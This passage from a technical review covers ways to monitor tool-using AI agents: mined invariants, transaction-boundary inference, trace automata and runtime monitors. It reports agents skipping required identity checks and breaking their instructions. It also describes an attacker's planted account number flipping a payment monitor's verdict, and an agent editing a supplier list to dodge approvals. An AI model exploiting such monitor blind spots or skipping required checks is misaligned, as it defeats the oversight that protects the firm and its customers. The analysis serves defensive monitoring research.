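Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 runs from τ²-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a perfect outcome score in 58 runs, but AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of them. Most of that model's violations harmed no records. In 449 of 723 cases, it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. More seriously, o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times before changing a customer's account.

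AgentPex is weaker at detecting wrong results. Its score for compliance with the output rules ranked a failed run below a successful one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sharma and colleagues explain that an error in the database doesn't always show up in the conversation.

AgentPex also goes beyond the stated rules in one way, by having a language model predict the steps each task should take. In one run, the agent cancelled the right two flights, but AgentPex flagged it for not rereading the bookings afterwards. Rereading them may be sensible, but that requirement came from the model's predicted plan rather than a stated rule.

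### How invariant mining works

Many of a firm's rules may never appear in its agents' instructions. *Invariant mining* looks for them in records of what happened. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, developed the method for ordinary programs, in a tool now called Daikon. It works in three steps:

1. Propose candidate conditions from a fixed list of forms, such as $x \ge c$, $x = y$ or $x = ay + bz + c$.
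2. Test the candidates on recorded runs, and drop each one as soon as a run contradicts it.
3. Report the survivors, unless they could easily have held by coincidence.

In one test, Ernst and colleagues ran a list-summing program on 100 random lists of numbers. The tool correctly found that the result always equalled the sum of the list. It also reported that every list had between 7 and 13 elements, which was true of the test data but not a requirement of the program. When they used more varied lists, most such accidental conditions disappeared.

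The test for coincidence uses simple probability. Suppose a variable ranges over $r$ possible values, including zero, and zero never appears in $v$ records. If all values were equally likely, the chance of this would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^{v}.$$

With 200 equally likely values and 100 records, there is a 61% chance that zero never appears, so its absence is weak evidence of a rule. With 1,000 records the chance falls to 0.7%, and "never zero" becomes a plausible rule. For upper and lower limits, the tool examines the values near the highest and lowest recorded. It reports a limit if those values are about as common as expected, or if the extreme value itself is unusually common, which suggests that something cut off the values beyond it.

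Many conditions that survive testing are still wrong. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) compared Daikon with Oca, a tool in which a language model reads the program and proposes the candidate conditions. Two reviewers judged 50 surviving conditions from each tool without knowing which tool had produced them, and a third author settled disagreements. They found that 76% of Daikon's conditions and 18% of Oca's weren't true of the program in general and had survived only because no test contradicted them. Oca's conditions exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, compared with 4 for Daikon's.

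These percentages count wrong rules, and a wrong rule causes a false alarm only when a legitimate history breaks it. The sample is small and covers only Java programs, but it suggests that a language model removes many accidental patterns by understanding names and purposes.

Proposing more conditions doesn't necessarily help. In *SemLoc* (2026), a study of locating bugs, Daikon produced 78 conditions per program and the language models produced 3.4. Violations of the models' conditions pointed to the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's. The comparison favours the models because they had access to the failing tests, while Daikon had only the passing ones.

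### How MINES finds rules for web applications

Zhang, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *MINES*, apply a similar combination to web applications. Other programs use such an application through its API, a set of operations such as "refund order", much as an agent uses tools. MINES works in five steps:

1. It treats each operation as a table. "Refund order" becomes a table with a column for the order number, and each logged call becomes a row. Details of the login session go into another table.
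2. A language model proposes links between tables. For example, the order number in a refund call refers to a row in the orders table. Simple statistical tests remove unlikely links.
3. MINES joins the linked tables, and the model writes constraints on the combined columns as Python code. A price might have to be positive, or an order might have to belong to the logged-in user.
4. MINES runs this code on logs of normal use. If a constraint raises an alarm, the model receives the counterexample and can revise the constraint or drop it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, MINES discards it.
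5. The surviving code checks new logs.

The model starts from field names and types, which are much shorter than the logs and contain fewer accidental patterns. When Zhang and colleagues gave it raw log entries instead, the share of attacks caught fell from 94.8% to 89.6% on one application and from 91.7% to 75.0% on another.

### The double refund

Train-Ticket, a booking system that researchers use for testing, has a flaw that lets a customer get a refund twice. Normally, the customer looks up her orders, chooses one and requests a refund. An attacker does the same and then sends the refund request again.

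| Log entry | Rule: a query for the order comes first | Rule: the order's status is "paid" |
|---|---|---|
| Query order 118 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Refund order 118 | Passes | Passes |
| Refund order 118 again | Passes | Fails |

WebNorm, an earlier tool that learns rules from log entries, inferred the rule about the query. The rule holds in normal use because customers have to find an order before they can select it. But the second refund also comes after the query, so the attack satisfies the rule.

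MINES inferred that the refunded order must exist in the orders table with the status "paid". The first refund changes the status, so the second breaks the rule. The status was in the database but not in the log, so WebNorm couldn't use it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that, for agents, the value of a formal check depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express.

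A rule allowing one refund per order would also have caught this attack, using only the log. But it would miss a second refund if staff had made the first through a system the log didn't cover.

MINES checks calls some time after they happen, when even a legitimately refunded order no longer has the status "paid". It therefore replays the database's record of changes to recover the status at the time of each call. Without this replay, the share of attacks caught on Train-Ticket fell from 94.8% to 88.4%. Because of the delay, MINES also finds the second refund only after the money has gone. A firm could presumably run the same code before each payment commits, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

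The corresponding rule at the firm would let an agent pay only unpaid invoices. This would stop an agent from paying an invoice that a clerk settled yesterday, but it might not stop a duplicate payment after a timeout. If the agent marks the invoice as settled in a separate, later call, the invoice is still marked "unpaid" when the second payment arrives.

### Results on five applications

Zhang and colleagues compared MINES with WebNorm and two neural networks, LogFormer and LogRobust, which learn from examples of both normal use and attacks. Each cell below gives the share of attacks caught, with precision (the share of alarms that were correct) in brackets.

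| Application | MINES | WebNorm | LogFormer | LogRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-Ticket | 94.8% (100%) | 70.4% (100%) | 76.4% (27.2%) | 65.0% (12.0%) |
| NiceFish | 91.7% (100%) | 75.0% (100%) | 70.2% (30.1%) | 54.0% (20.7%) |
| Gitea | 95.6% (100%) | 17.6% (100%) | 47.4% (48.1%) | 97.0% (64.0%) |
| Mastodon | 83.3% (100%) | 66.7% (100%) | 62.5% (45.4%) | 100% (23.3%) |
| NextCloud | 90.6% (100%) | 75.0% (100%) | 30.0% (5.9%) | 100% (6.4%) |

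LogRobust caught more attacks on the last three applications but raised many false alarms. MINES raised none on the normal test logs, about 400 groups of 20 entries for Train-Ticket and 186 for NiceFish. Scripts generated those logs, so they are weak evidence of the false alarm rate in practice.

The paper also reports that filtering reduced false alarms to zero, from 19.7% of log entries on Train-Ticket and 89.2% on NiceFish. MINES appears to have used the same entries for filtering, so these zeros aren't independent evidence. The starting figures are more informative because they measure how often the unfiltered constraints flagged normal entries. They don't measure how many constraints were bad, since one bad constraint can flag many entries.

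The attacks that the researchers scripted by hand were also harder to detect than those they made by inserting bad values into normal logs. On Train-Ticket and NiceFish, MINES caught all the inserted attacks but only 89.6% and 83.4% of the scripted ones. The attacks on the other three applications were all inserted.

One attack that MINES missed set a train's seat class to 5, when only 0 and 1 were valid. The schema didn't list the valid values, and the language model didn't infer them. Adding one line of documentation fixed this. Daikon looks for variables that take only a few values, so a miner working from recorded values might have found the rule without documentation.

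MINES also depends on meaningful names. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the names to single letters or similar fragments, the share of attacks it caught fell from 94% to 84%. Language-model fees were low, at about $21 for Train-Ticket and $14 for NiceFish.

All these tests concern people tampering with web applications, and none involved agents. An agent's tool call has much the same form as a web request, so the method should be fairly easy to adapt. But a tampered request often contains a value that no legitimate user would send, whereas each of the firm's three payments of 2,500 was ordinary.

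### What the firm's records could reveal

Suppose the owner has not written down any of her three rules but has a two-year log of legitimate payments. Whether a mining program can recover a rule from the log depends on how close past payments came to that rule's limit.

| Rule | Records that would reveal it | Records that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Combined balance of at least 32,000 | Many balances at or just above 32,000 | A lowest balance of 37,500 |
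| Approval for a payment above 5,000 | Payments of 4,950 without approval and 5,050 with it | No payment above 3,000 |
| Approval when a supplier's daily total exceeds 6,000 | Several small payments a day, with approval only once the total passes 6,000 | One payment per supplier per day |

The floor is a limit on $O + R$, and the 1999 method already tests conditions on the sum of two variables. If staff often delayed or reduced payments to stay above 32,000, many balances would be at or near that figure, and the miner could then report it as a limit.

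If the combined balance never fell below 37,500, the log can't show where the floor is. Writing $O_t$ and $R_t$ for the balances after transaction $t$, every floor $F$ that satisfies

$$F \le \min_t\,(O_t + R_t)$$

fits the log equally well. A miner that adopts the lowest observed balance would set the floor at 37,500 and refuse a legitimate payment that left 35,500. A miner that ignores weakly supported limits would set no floor, and nothing would stop payments from taking the firm below 32,000.

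Records of refused payments would narrow the range. If somebody once refused a payment because it would have left a balance of 31,900, the floor must be above 31,900. But this requires a log that includes both the refusal and the reason for it, and a log of successful payments has neither.

MINES would probably not find the floor even in a log full of balances near 32,000, because it links a payment only to the paying account's row and the floor also depends on the other account's row. A miner can find the limit on a supplier's daily total only if it adds up each supplier's payments by day. Someone has to include such totals among the quantities to examine, or a language model has to suggest them.

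The schema can sometimes reveal a rule that the payments don't. If the suppliers table has a column called "daily approval limit", a language model could propose the rule even if nobody has ever come near the limit. If the figure appears in neither the schema nor the payments, it can't be inferred.

The log must also be free of violations. If the combined balance once fell to 31,000 and nobody noticed, a strict miner would discard the true floor because that record contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by running each application in a secure environment to collect normal logs, which a firm can't do with payments it has already made. A legitimate transfer that briefly takes the combined balance below the floor can cause the same error, so the miner needs information about which steps belong together.

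Mining can also turn a habit into a rule. If every past invoice was paid from Operations, a miner might infer that invoices must be paid from there. It would then flag the 3,000 payment from Reserve whether or not the owner needed that money for her tax bill.

### Errors in inferred tool contracts

*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) infers a contract for each tool, instead of rules about the whole database. The contract lists the tool's preconditions (what must be available before the agent uses it), its effects and a risk level. A filter uses the contracts to decide which tools to offer the agent at each step.

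Babu and Iyer built 100 synthetic tools with known contracts and gave language models increasing amounts of evidence about them. The F1 scores below account for both missed and spurious items, and a perfect score is 1. The first four rows are averages across models, and the last is for Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

| Evidence | Preconditions, F1 | Effects, F1 | Exact contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
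| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| The above, plus schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The above, plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation and recorded runs | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

Documentation made the inferred effects slightly worse. For example, it might describe a calendar search as returning a list of events when the next tool needs the identifier of one event. With Opus 4.8's contracts from documentation alone, the filter offered the right next tool in 84.1% of 283 steps and no tool in 7.8%. With recorded runs, it offered the right tool every time.

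The recorded runs were mostly successful solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, so the model had seen the same kinds of connections that the test required. This makes the perfect score less impressive. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that real logs may omit rare but valid uses of a tool.

The near-perfect scores for preconditions are also weak evidence that payment rules can be inferred. In this study, a precondition is information that the tool needs, such as an event identifier, and schemas often list it. The contract for a payment tool might correctly require an invoice number and an account without including the 32,000 floor. Even an accurate contract doesn't specify the user's goal. *GIST-CMTF* (2026), a related study, notes that the filter still needs a target goal.

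### Rules mined from agents' own records

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) provides a test closer to the firm's situation. It inferred rules from agents' tool calls in normal runs, learning which calls usually followed one another and which inputs led to which actions. One of the simulated agents handled purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It identified the category of goods, the size of the budget and the purchasing method, then submitted the request.

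The researchers constructed 300 abnormal purchasing runs, half of them by slightly altering normal tasks or tool responses. TraceAegis, using the model GPT-OSS-120B, caught 93.3% of the abnormal runs, while the same model without the mined rules caught 49.0%. But the rules also appear to have raised false alarms from about 7 to about 18 in 300 normal runs, based on the reported scores.

This is better evidence about agents than the MINES results, although the purchases were simulated and the test didn't involve a limit on shared balances. Learning from past behaviour also carries a risk. By design, new records can add to the relationships that TraceAegis accepts but can't remove any, so it could come to accept an unnoticed violation in the log as normal behaviour.

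*AgentGuard* (2026) instead learns rules for coding agents from reviewed failures. This avoids mistaking a habit for a requirement, but somebody has to recognize a failure before the system can learn from it.

Babu and Iyer recommend that people review inferred contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share things. Review is useful but unreliable. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (2019) describes a study by Staats and colleagues in which users accepted 26% to 59% of incorrect program invariants and rejected 9% to 32% of correct ones. The firm's owner should do better with rules about her own money. If a miner infers a floor of 37,500, she can correct it to 32,000, which makes it a declared rule.

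## Inferring which steps belong together

To apply the 32,000 floor the owner declared, a detector must determine where each transaction ends. Suppose each account holds 20,000 at the start of the morning and the log contains two entries.

| Time | Entry | Combined balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 9,000 leaves Operations | 31,000 |
| 10:04 | 9,000 enters Reserve | 40,000 |

The temporary drop to 31,000 is harmless if the entries are the two halves of a transfer. If the first was an approved payment to a supplier and the second was a payment from a customer, they are separate transactions, and the first one took the balance below the floor. A detector that always groups such entries would miss this violation, and one that never groups them would raise a false alarm on the transfer.

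The number of possible groupings grows quickly with the length of the log. There are 512 ways to cut ten log entries into consecutive transactions, and 115,975 ways to group them if transactions can overlap in time. The detector can't choose a grouping because it satisfies the floor. If it treats the whole log as one transaction, any log that ends above 32,000 passes, regardless of the values in between. The detector therefore needs evidence for boundaries that doesn't come from the rule being checked. Most methods for finding such evidence come from research on ordinary software, where programmers also forget to mark which operations belong together.

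### Pairs of steps that nothing should interrupt

Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that execute at the same time and share memory, much as the firm's agents share accounts. In *AVIO*, Lu, Tucek and colleagues (2006) observed that programmers tend to assume, often unconsciously, that nearby operations will run without interruption. Their detector, also called AVIO, is meant to infer these assumptions.

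It works with a very small unit, two consecutive accesses by one thread to the same variable. Another thread can read or write that variable in between, which gives eight combinations. Four are harmless because the result matches some one-at-a-time order. The other four look like this when agents share a balance:

| Agent A | Agent B | Agent A again | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Writes | Reads | A gets two different balances |
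| Writes | Writes | Reads | A doesn't get back the balance it wrote |
| Writes | Reads | Writes | B uses a half-finished figure |
| Reads | Writes | Writes | A erases B's change, a lost update |

Sometimes the programmer wants this kind of interruption. For example, an agent waiting for a manager to approve an invoice reads the same field repeatedly and can continue only if somebody changes it between two reads.

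AVIO distinguishes these cases by studying runs that are known to be correct. It first assumes that every pair of accesses must be free of harmful interruptions. Whenever a correct run contains such an interruption, AVIO drops the assumption for that pair. It drops the assumption for the approval field almost immediately, because the interruption happens in every correct run. AVIO treats the remaining pairs as inferred rules and reports any later run that breaks one.

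Lu and colleagues tested AVIO on six real bugs from the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the Mozilla browser, and it found five. They ran one older method on the same bugs and worked out by analysis what two others would find, and the totals were three, three and one. On the server programs, AVIO's software version wrongly flagged an average of 3.25 places in the code, compared with 81.5 for the older method they ran. AVIO needed no annotations from programmers, and training on 100 server requests was enough to remove most of the false alarms.

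The software version made a set of benchmark programs run 25 times slower on average. The slowdown would matter much less for agents, which make few tool calls and spend most of their time reasoning.

Correct runs to learn from could be harder to find for agents than for threads. Lu and colleagues rely on the fact that threads rarely interrupt each other harmfully, so nearly all runs are good examples. Agents leave much longer gaps between steps, and in Khan's document-editing task, every session contained a stale generation. If somebody labelled those sessions correct because the documents looked fine, AVIO would learn to treat the interruptions as normal.

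AVIO would also fail to group the steps of the firm's transfer. It can infer that reading the Operations balance and then writing it belong together, but not that a withdrawal from Operations and a deposit into Reserve do, because they change different variables. The one bug it missed was of this type. MySQL deleted a table's contents and recorded the deletion in a log, but nothing kept the two steps together.

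### Data that should change together

*MUVI* (2007) looks for groups of related variables in a program's source code. For example, MySQL stores the name of a database in one variable and the name's length in another, so code that changes the name should also update or check the length. *MUVI* counts two accesses as occurring together if they are in the same function and no more than about ten lines apart. It infers a link from variable $x$ to variable $y$ if their accesses occur together at least ten times and an access to $y$ accompanies at least 80% of the accesses to $x$.

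The tool inferred more than 6,000 links in Linux, Mozilla, MySQL and PostgreSQL without any annotations, and about 83% of them were real. The researchers then looked for code that updated one linked variable and ignored the other. Of the 100 highest-ranked reports from this search, 39 were new bugs, 20 were bad practice that did no harm yet, and 41 were false alarms. Developers had confirmed 17 of the new bugs by the time of publication. The links also helped existing detectors identify four of five known concurrency bugs that involved several variables.

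The 80% requirement has a direction, which creates a problem for the firm. Suppose someone applied the same method to two years of account records. They contain 400 withdrawals from Operations, 40 of which were halves of transfers to Reserve, and no other money ever entered Reserve. Then

$$\frac{40}{400} = 10\% \text{ of withdrawals come with a deposit,} \qquad \frac{40}{40} = 100\% \text{ of deposits come with a withdrawal.}$$

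The method would learn that a deposit into Reserve requires a withdrawal from Operations, but not that the withdrawal requires the deposit. It would therefore flag a deposit with no matching withdrawal but miss a withdrawal with no matching deposit, which is the result when an agent crashes halfway through a transfer.

A more detailed log would solve this. If each withdrawal records its destination, the method can be applied separately to the 40 withdrawals bound for Reserve, all of which have a matching deposit. But somebody has to record the destination before the crash. MUVI's extension missed only one known concurrency bug, for a similar reason. The program changed a row count many times but had to update a log only after the final change, so the two changed together only some of the time.

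In 2006, Vaziri, Tip and Dolby proposed having programmers declare the groups instead. An *atomic set* is a group of memory locations that share a consistency property, and a *unit of work* is code that preserves that property. The resulting correctness condition, *atomic-set serializability*, requires the units of work to be serializable for each atomic set considered separately. Hammer, Dolby and colleagues later presented a detector for violations of this condition.

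Suppose the firm puts its two balances in one atomic set and a supplier's phone number in another. An agent looks up the phone number and then pays from Operations. A clerk reads the Operations balance before the payment and corrects the phone number after the agent has read it. The ordinary graph test finds a loop, because each of them changed something the other had already read. When each atomic set is tested separately, there is only one arrow in each, so the history passes. That result is correct if the phone number has nothing to do with the balances.

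Declaring the sets takes work, and a wrong declaration can hide a real conflict. If the firm put Operations and Reserve in separate sets, the write skew that took the combined balance to 30,000 would also satisfy the condition. The condition covers only data races (unsynchronized access to a single location) if every location has its own set, and becomes ordinary serializability if all locations share one set. A firm could reasonably let a tool like MUVI propose the sets and ask a person to confirm them, since there are far fewer kinds of data than transactions.

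### Finding possible failures in a database log

Atomic sets describe which data belong together, but a detector also needs information about which operations form a unit of work. Database programmers are supposed to mark these units but often make mistakes. In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) searched online shop software for the consequences of these mistakes.

They give the example of an account that holds 100. The code checks that the balance covers a withdrawal and then writes the new balance. Two requests for 99 arrive together, both read 100, and the customer withdraws 198. Two different mistakes could allow this:

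- The code doesn't put the read and the write in one transaction, so even serializable isolation doesn't help. Warszawski and Bailis call this a *scope-based* anomaly.
- The code uses a transaction, but the database runs at a weak isolation level that lets the two withdrawals overlap. This is a *level-based* anomaly, and a stricter level prevents it.

Their method can find either mistake from a log of normal activity in which nothing has gone wrong:

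1. Send the shop ordinary requests, such as adding an item to a cart and checking out, and log every database operation.
2. Group the operations by the request that caused them.
3. Build a graph that represents all the ways in which these requests, including repeated copies of them, could overlap. The number of possible schedules is infinite, but the graph is finite.
4. Search the graph for behaviour that no one-at-a-time order of requests could produce.
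5. Discard cases that the isolation level or the application's own locks make impossible.

The fourth step finds every anomaly that the logged requests could produce. This is much better than waiting for a failure, because a shop with little traffic may run for years before two requests overlap at the wrong moment, while an attacker can send thousands at once. In 2014, attackers used this method to take all the coins held by Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, which then had to shut down.

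Warszawski and Bailis examined 12 shop applications, which ran on about two million websites, and verified 22 attacks. In Magento, OpenCart and Oscar, a customer could buy one gift card and spend it any number of times by sending several checkout requests at the same time. All 22 worked at the default isolation levels of popular databases. In 17 of them, the programmers had set the transaction boundaries incorrectly, so the attack would have worked even at the strictest isolation level.

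These results are strong evidence that wrong boundaries cause exploitable faults in widely used software, but weaker evidence that a program can infer the right ones. Warszawski and Bailis supplied the boundaries themselves by assuming that each request to the shop should behave as one transaction. That assumption is sensible for a checkout, but an agent's withdrawal and deposit would arrive as two requests, and the method would treat them as two transactions.

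A firm that labels every call with a task identifier could group operations by task and run the same analysis. The log would have to cover a wide range of tasks, because the graph only includes overlaps between recorded sequences. Unlike a shop's checkout code, which issues much the same operations each time, an agent may later choose a new sequence.

The method also depended on people to decide which anomalies mattered. For example, nobody loses money if two customers overwrite each other's entry in a list of recently viewed products. Warszawski and Bailis looked for violations of invariants, or rules that must always hold, that are common to nearly all shops: customers must pay for what they receive, a gift card can't buy more than its value, and stock records must be right. They write that determining an application's invariants more generally requires a user's help, invariant mining or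 program analysis.

A later tool, *RACEDB* (Chen, Kwon and Lee, 2025), reduces this dependence by replaying the suspicious requests both one after another and overlapping. It reports a fault if a value that later steps depend on differs between the two runs. For a single-use coupon, the usage count was 1 when the requests ran in turn and 2 when they overlapped. Nobody had to state that a coupon works only once, because the tool compared the overlapping run with the program's own behaviour in the serial run. It found 39 such faults in 14 web applications, compared with 19 for existing tools.

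This comparison assumes that the serial run is correct. If one agent makes the three payments of 2,500 to a supplier, replaying them one at a time gives the same total of 7,500, so the comparison shows no difference.

### The usual order of steps

Agents' own records may also show which steps normally go together. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turn a collection of recorded runs into a *finite-state machine*, a map of which steps can follow each step. They first reduce each message to a short label, such as the name of the tool the agent called. The machine has a start state and one state for each label. Arrows show which labels have followed which, leaving out any step from one label to another that occurs only once in the records, unless it is the only way to continue.

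The machine also stores how often each step follows another. If $C(q,a)$ is the number of times that step $a$ followed state $q$, and there are $m$ possible steps, the estimated probability of $a$ is

$$\hat{P}(a \mid q) = \frac{C(q,a) + 1}{\sum_{a'} C(q,a') + m}.$$

Suppose the firm's agents can read a balance, withdraw, deposit or pay. After 100 past withdrawals, the next step was a deposit 96 times and a balance lookup 4 times. The estimated probability that a deposit comes next is 97/104, or about 93%. For a payment it is 1/104, or about 1%, so a payment directly after a withdrawal would stand out. The high probability of a deposit is also evidence that withdrawals and deposits belong together. One could try to place boundaries where the next step becomes hard to predict, but Cho and colleagues instead treat each recorded run as a unit from the start.

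They tested the method on 12 public datasets, including recordings of agents that fix software, browse websites and serve customers. The state machines were small, with 7 to 43 states. On τ²-bench, a single machine built from the runs of four language models could replay all of their runs. This suggests that the order of steps depends more on the tools and tasks than on the model, so a firm might be able to keep its machine when it changes models.

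However, whether a run fitted the machine did not help predict failure. Cho and colleagues measure prediction by the chance that a randomly chosen failed run ranks as riskier than a successful one, where guessing would score 0.5. Fit alone scored about 0.5. This isn't surprising, since they built the machines from both failed and successful runs, so the machines include common ways of failing.

Prediction improved greatly with a classifier trained on details such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its steps were. It scored 0.94 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks and 0.80 on SWE-agent, a dataset of software repairs. The classifier learned from runs already labelled as successes or failures. A firm would need similar labels, and it probably wouldn't have them for violations that nobody noticed.

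A simpler monitor, which flagged SWE-agent runs after about a third of their steps, achieved an F1 score of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed. The monitor scored a more realistic 0.66 on the ranking measure at about the same stage.

The method can miss incomplete transactions. It accepts every state as a stopping point, so a run that ends after the withdrawal still fits perfectly. A firm could add an explicit "finished" step, which would make a run that stopped early look unusual. The method also misses some runs that lack a single step. When Cho and colleagues deleted one step from real runs, the machines rejected 61% to 98% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset, and deletions were the hardest kind of alteration to detect.

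The labels also omit amounts and recipients, so three payments of 2,500 to one supplier produce the same sequence as three payments to different suppliers, although only the payments to one supplier need approval.

Most failures in these tests were failures to complete a task, so they provide little evidence about broken rules on shared data. Khan's detector did run on data that several agents were changing, but it didn't have to infer boundaries because each operation's start and commit were recorded.

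### Assigning steps to the right supplier and task

All these methods need to know which log entries concern the same thing. Suppose two agents pay one supplier on the same day, and the log contains these entries:

| Time | Agent and session | Recipient in the log | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Agent A, session 1 | Harlow Paper Ltd | 2,500 |
| 11:40 | Agent B, session 1 | Harlow Paper | 2,500 |
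| 15:05 | Agent A, session 2 | HPL Supplies | 2,500 |

Grouped by recipient name or by session, no total exceeds 2,500. Grouped by agent, the highest is 5,000. Only when the detector assigns all three payments to the same supplier does it get 7,500, which is above the 6,000 limit. Writing $\ell(e)$ for the supplier to which the detector assigns payment $e$, and $x_e$ for the amount, the total for supplier $k$ is

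$$T_k = \sum_{e:\ \ell(e) = k} x_e.$$

The check fails if $\ell$ is wrong, even if the limit and the arithmetic are both right. It can also be too strict. If the detector merges two unrelated suppliers that each received 3,500, it triggers an approval request that no rule requires.

RaceDB's coupon example shows this problem in real software. The shop's code looked up the coupon by its text, "CODE24", but recorded its use under its ID, 3. Chen, Kwon and Lee explain that two earlier tools missed the fault because they looked for the same value in different queries. RaceDB found the link by following the data through the program. One query looked up "CODE24" and returned 3, and the code then inserted that 3 into the record of used coupons.

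With an agent, the link may pass through the language model instead. The agent reads "HPL Supplies" in an email, decides that this means Harlow Paper, and enters the supplier's number in the payment tool. No program code connects the name to the number. Cordon's record of which results drew on which earlier ones could show that the email influenced the payment, but not whether the agent identified the supplier correctly.

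A shared identifier is usually better evidence than a name. MINES used order numbers to link its tables, and the firm could link payments by the recipient's bank account. Even a shared account can mislead, because some suppliers sell their unpaid invoices to a finance company, and payments for several unrelated suppliers' invoices would then all go to that company's account.

Small error rates also add up. If a method assigns 98% of payments correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it correctly assigns all 20 payments in a supplier's monthly total is

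$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%.$$

A missing payment causes a wrong decision only if including it would have taken the total over a limit, so the rate of wrong decisions should be much lower than 33%. But someone who wants to avoid an approval can choose payments and names so that the missing payment keeps the total under the limit.

Decisions about linking can cause a violation, as when merging records helped take an insurance application below the threshold for human review. Kurady and colleagues point out that firms give software the authority to merge records for good reasons, such as reducing reviewers' workload. At the firm, merging the three names instead triggers an approval by raising the total. An agent that can edit the list of suppliers can therefore change which payments need approval without changing the limit, so the firm should keep that list outside the agent's control.

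Linking the steps of a task is harder than linking payments to a supplier, because a task often has no equivalent of a bank account number. If agent A looks up an invoice in the morning and pays it in a new session that afternoon, the lookup and the payment may share only an invoice number. Ordinary software can avoid most of this guesswork by creating a task identifier when the owner makes the request and attaching it to every later call. With the identifier, the firm also declares the task's outer boundary, so the detector doesn't have to infer it.

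## What cannot be detected without a statement of intent

Suppose a detector has correctly assigned every payment to its supplier. Two firms give it the same log for the same morning:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | Pays 2,500 to Harlow Paper |
| 11:40 | Pays 2,500 to Harlow Paper |

At the first firm, Harlow made one delivery and the agent paid the invoice twice. At the second, Harlow made two deliveries and sent two invoices, so the firm owed both payments.

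A detector that reads only this log can't tell the two histories apart, so it must either raise a false alarm at the second firm or miss the duplicate at the first. Training on other firms' logs might show how often such pairs are duplicates, which would help the designer choose which error to risk, but it wouldn't show which of the two firms had sent this log.

### Facts that would separate the two firms

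Several other facts could settle the question, though each can also mislead:

| Added fact | First firm | Second firm | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 118 on both payments | 118 and 121 | The firm pays one invoice in instalments, or the supplier bills one delivery twice |
| Delivery record | One delivery | Two deliveries | The supplier requires payment before delivery |
| The owner's answer | She ordered once | She ordered twice | A colleague placed the second order |

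If the log contains invoice numbers but the detector compares only amounts, a better detector would solve the problem. If nobody recorded the numbers, the firm has to change what it records.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a limit of the first kind. In each of two runs, an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. One payment goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, and the other goes to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. A check on the final call can't distinguish the runs without information about where the account number came from, but a check that also covers the earlier results can.

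The same study also found a limit of the second kind. Each run of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, has exactly one user message, after which the agent works alone. None of the 6,899 runs examined contains an approval, and better log analysis wouldn't find one, because the user had no later turn in which to give it. In τ-bench's simulated customer-service conversations, the agent must ask before it changes a record, and 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission from the user before the change. How much intent a detector can recover therefore depends partly on whether anyone had a chance to state it.

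An added fact also has to come from a source an attacker can't write to. One check in the study trusted any account number that had appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field. When the researchers planted one line in that format, the check reversed its verdict in 94% of the 403 banking runs it had flagged. They then required the number to come from the reply to a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped every attack of the kind they tested and didn't change the results on the original runs, although it wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the lookup tool. For the same reason, the firm's payment tool should read the invoice number from the invoice record rather than accept one the agent types.

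### Why rare violations produce mostly false alarms

A detector with the right facts still makes some errors, and these matter more when violations are rare. Suppose the firm's agents run 10,000 sequences a day, of which 10 are violations. The detector catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

$$10 \times 0.90 = 9 \text{ real alarms}, \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 100 \text{ false alarms}.$$

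The firm gets about 109 alarms a day, and only one in twelve is real. Reviewing them all would take about nine hours a day if each took five minutes.

For a violation rate $\pi$, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Catching every violation would add only one real alarm a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 19 alarms, nearly half of them real. For this firm, reducing false alarms is therefore much more useful than catching the last violation.

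The rate of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption, but most tests of detectors use a far higher one. VIGIL, the monitor for rules about earlier events, wrongly flagged 8 of 80 legitimate runs in a test where nearly half of all runs broke a rule. Most of its alarms in that test were correct. At the firm, wrongly flagging the same 10% of legitimate runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day.

### Where the figure of 29.3% comes from

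*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replayed recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o through MonPoly, a program that checks event logs against rules about order and time. Zheng and colleagues note that the formal monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

The researchers wrote five general rules. Each required an earlier approval for one type of risky action:

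- deleting or cancelling something
- removing a protection
- moving money
- sending information out
- changing a device or a setting

The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Because there were so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for their flag rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%.

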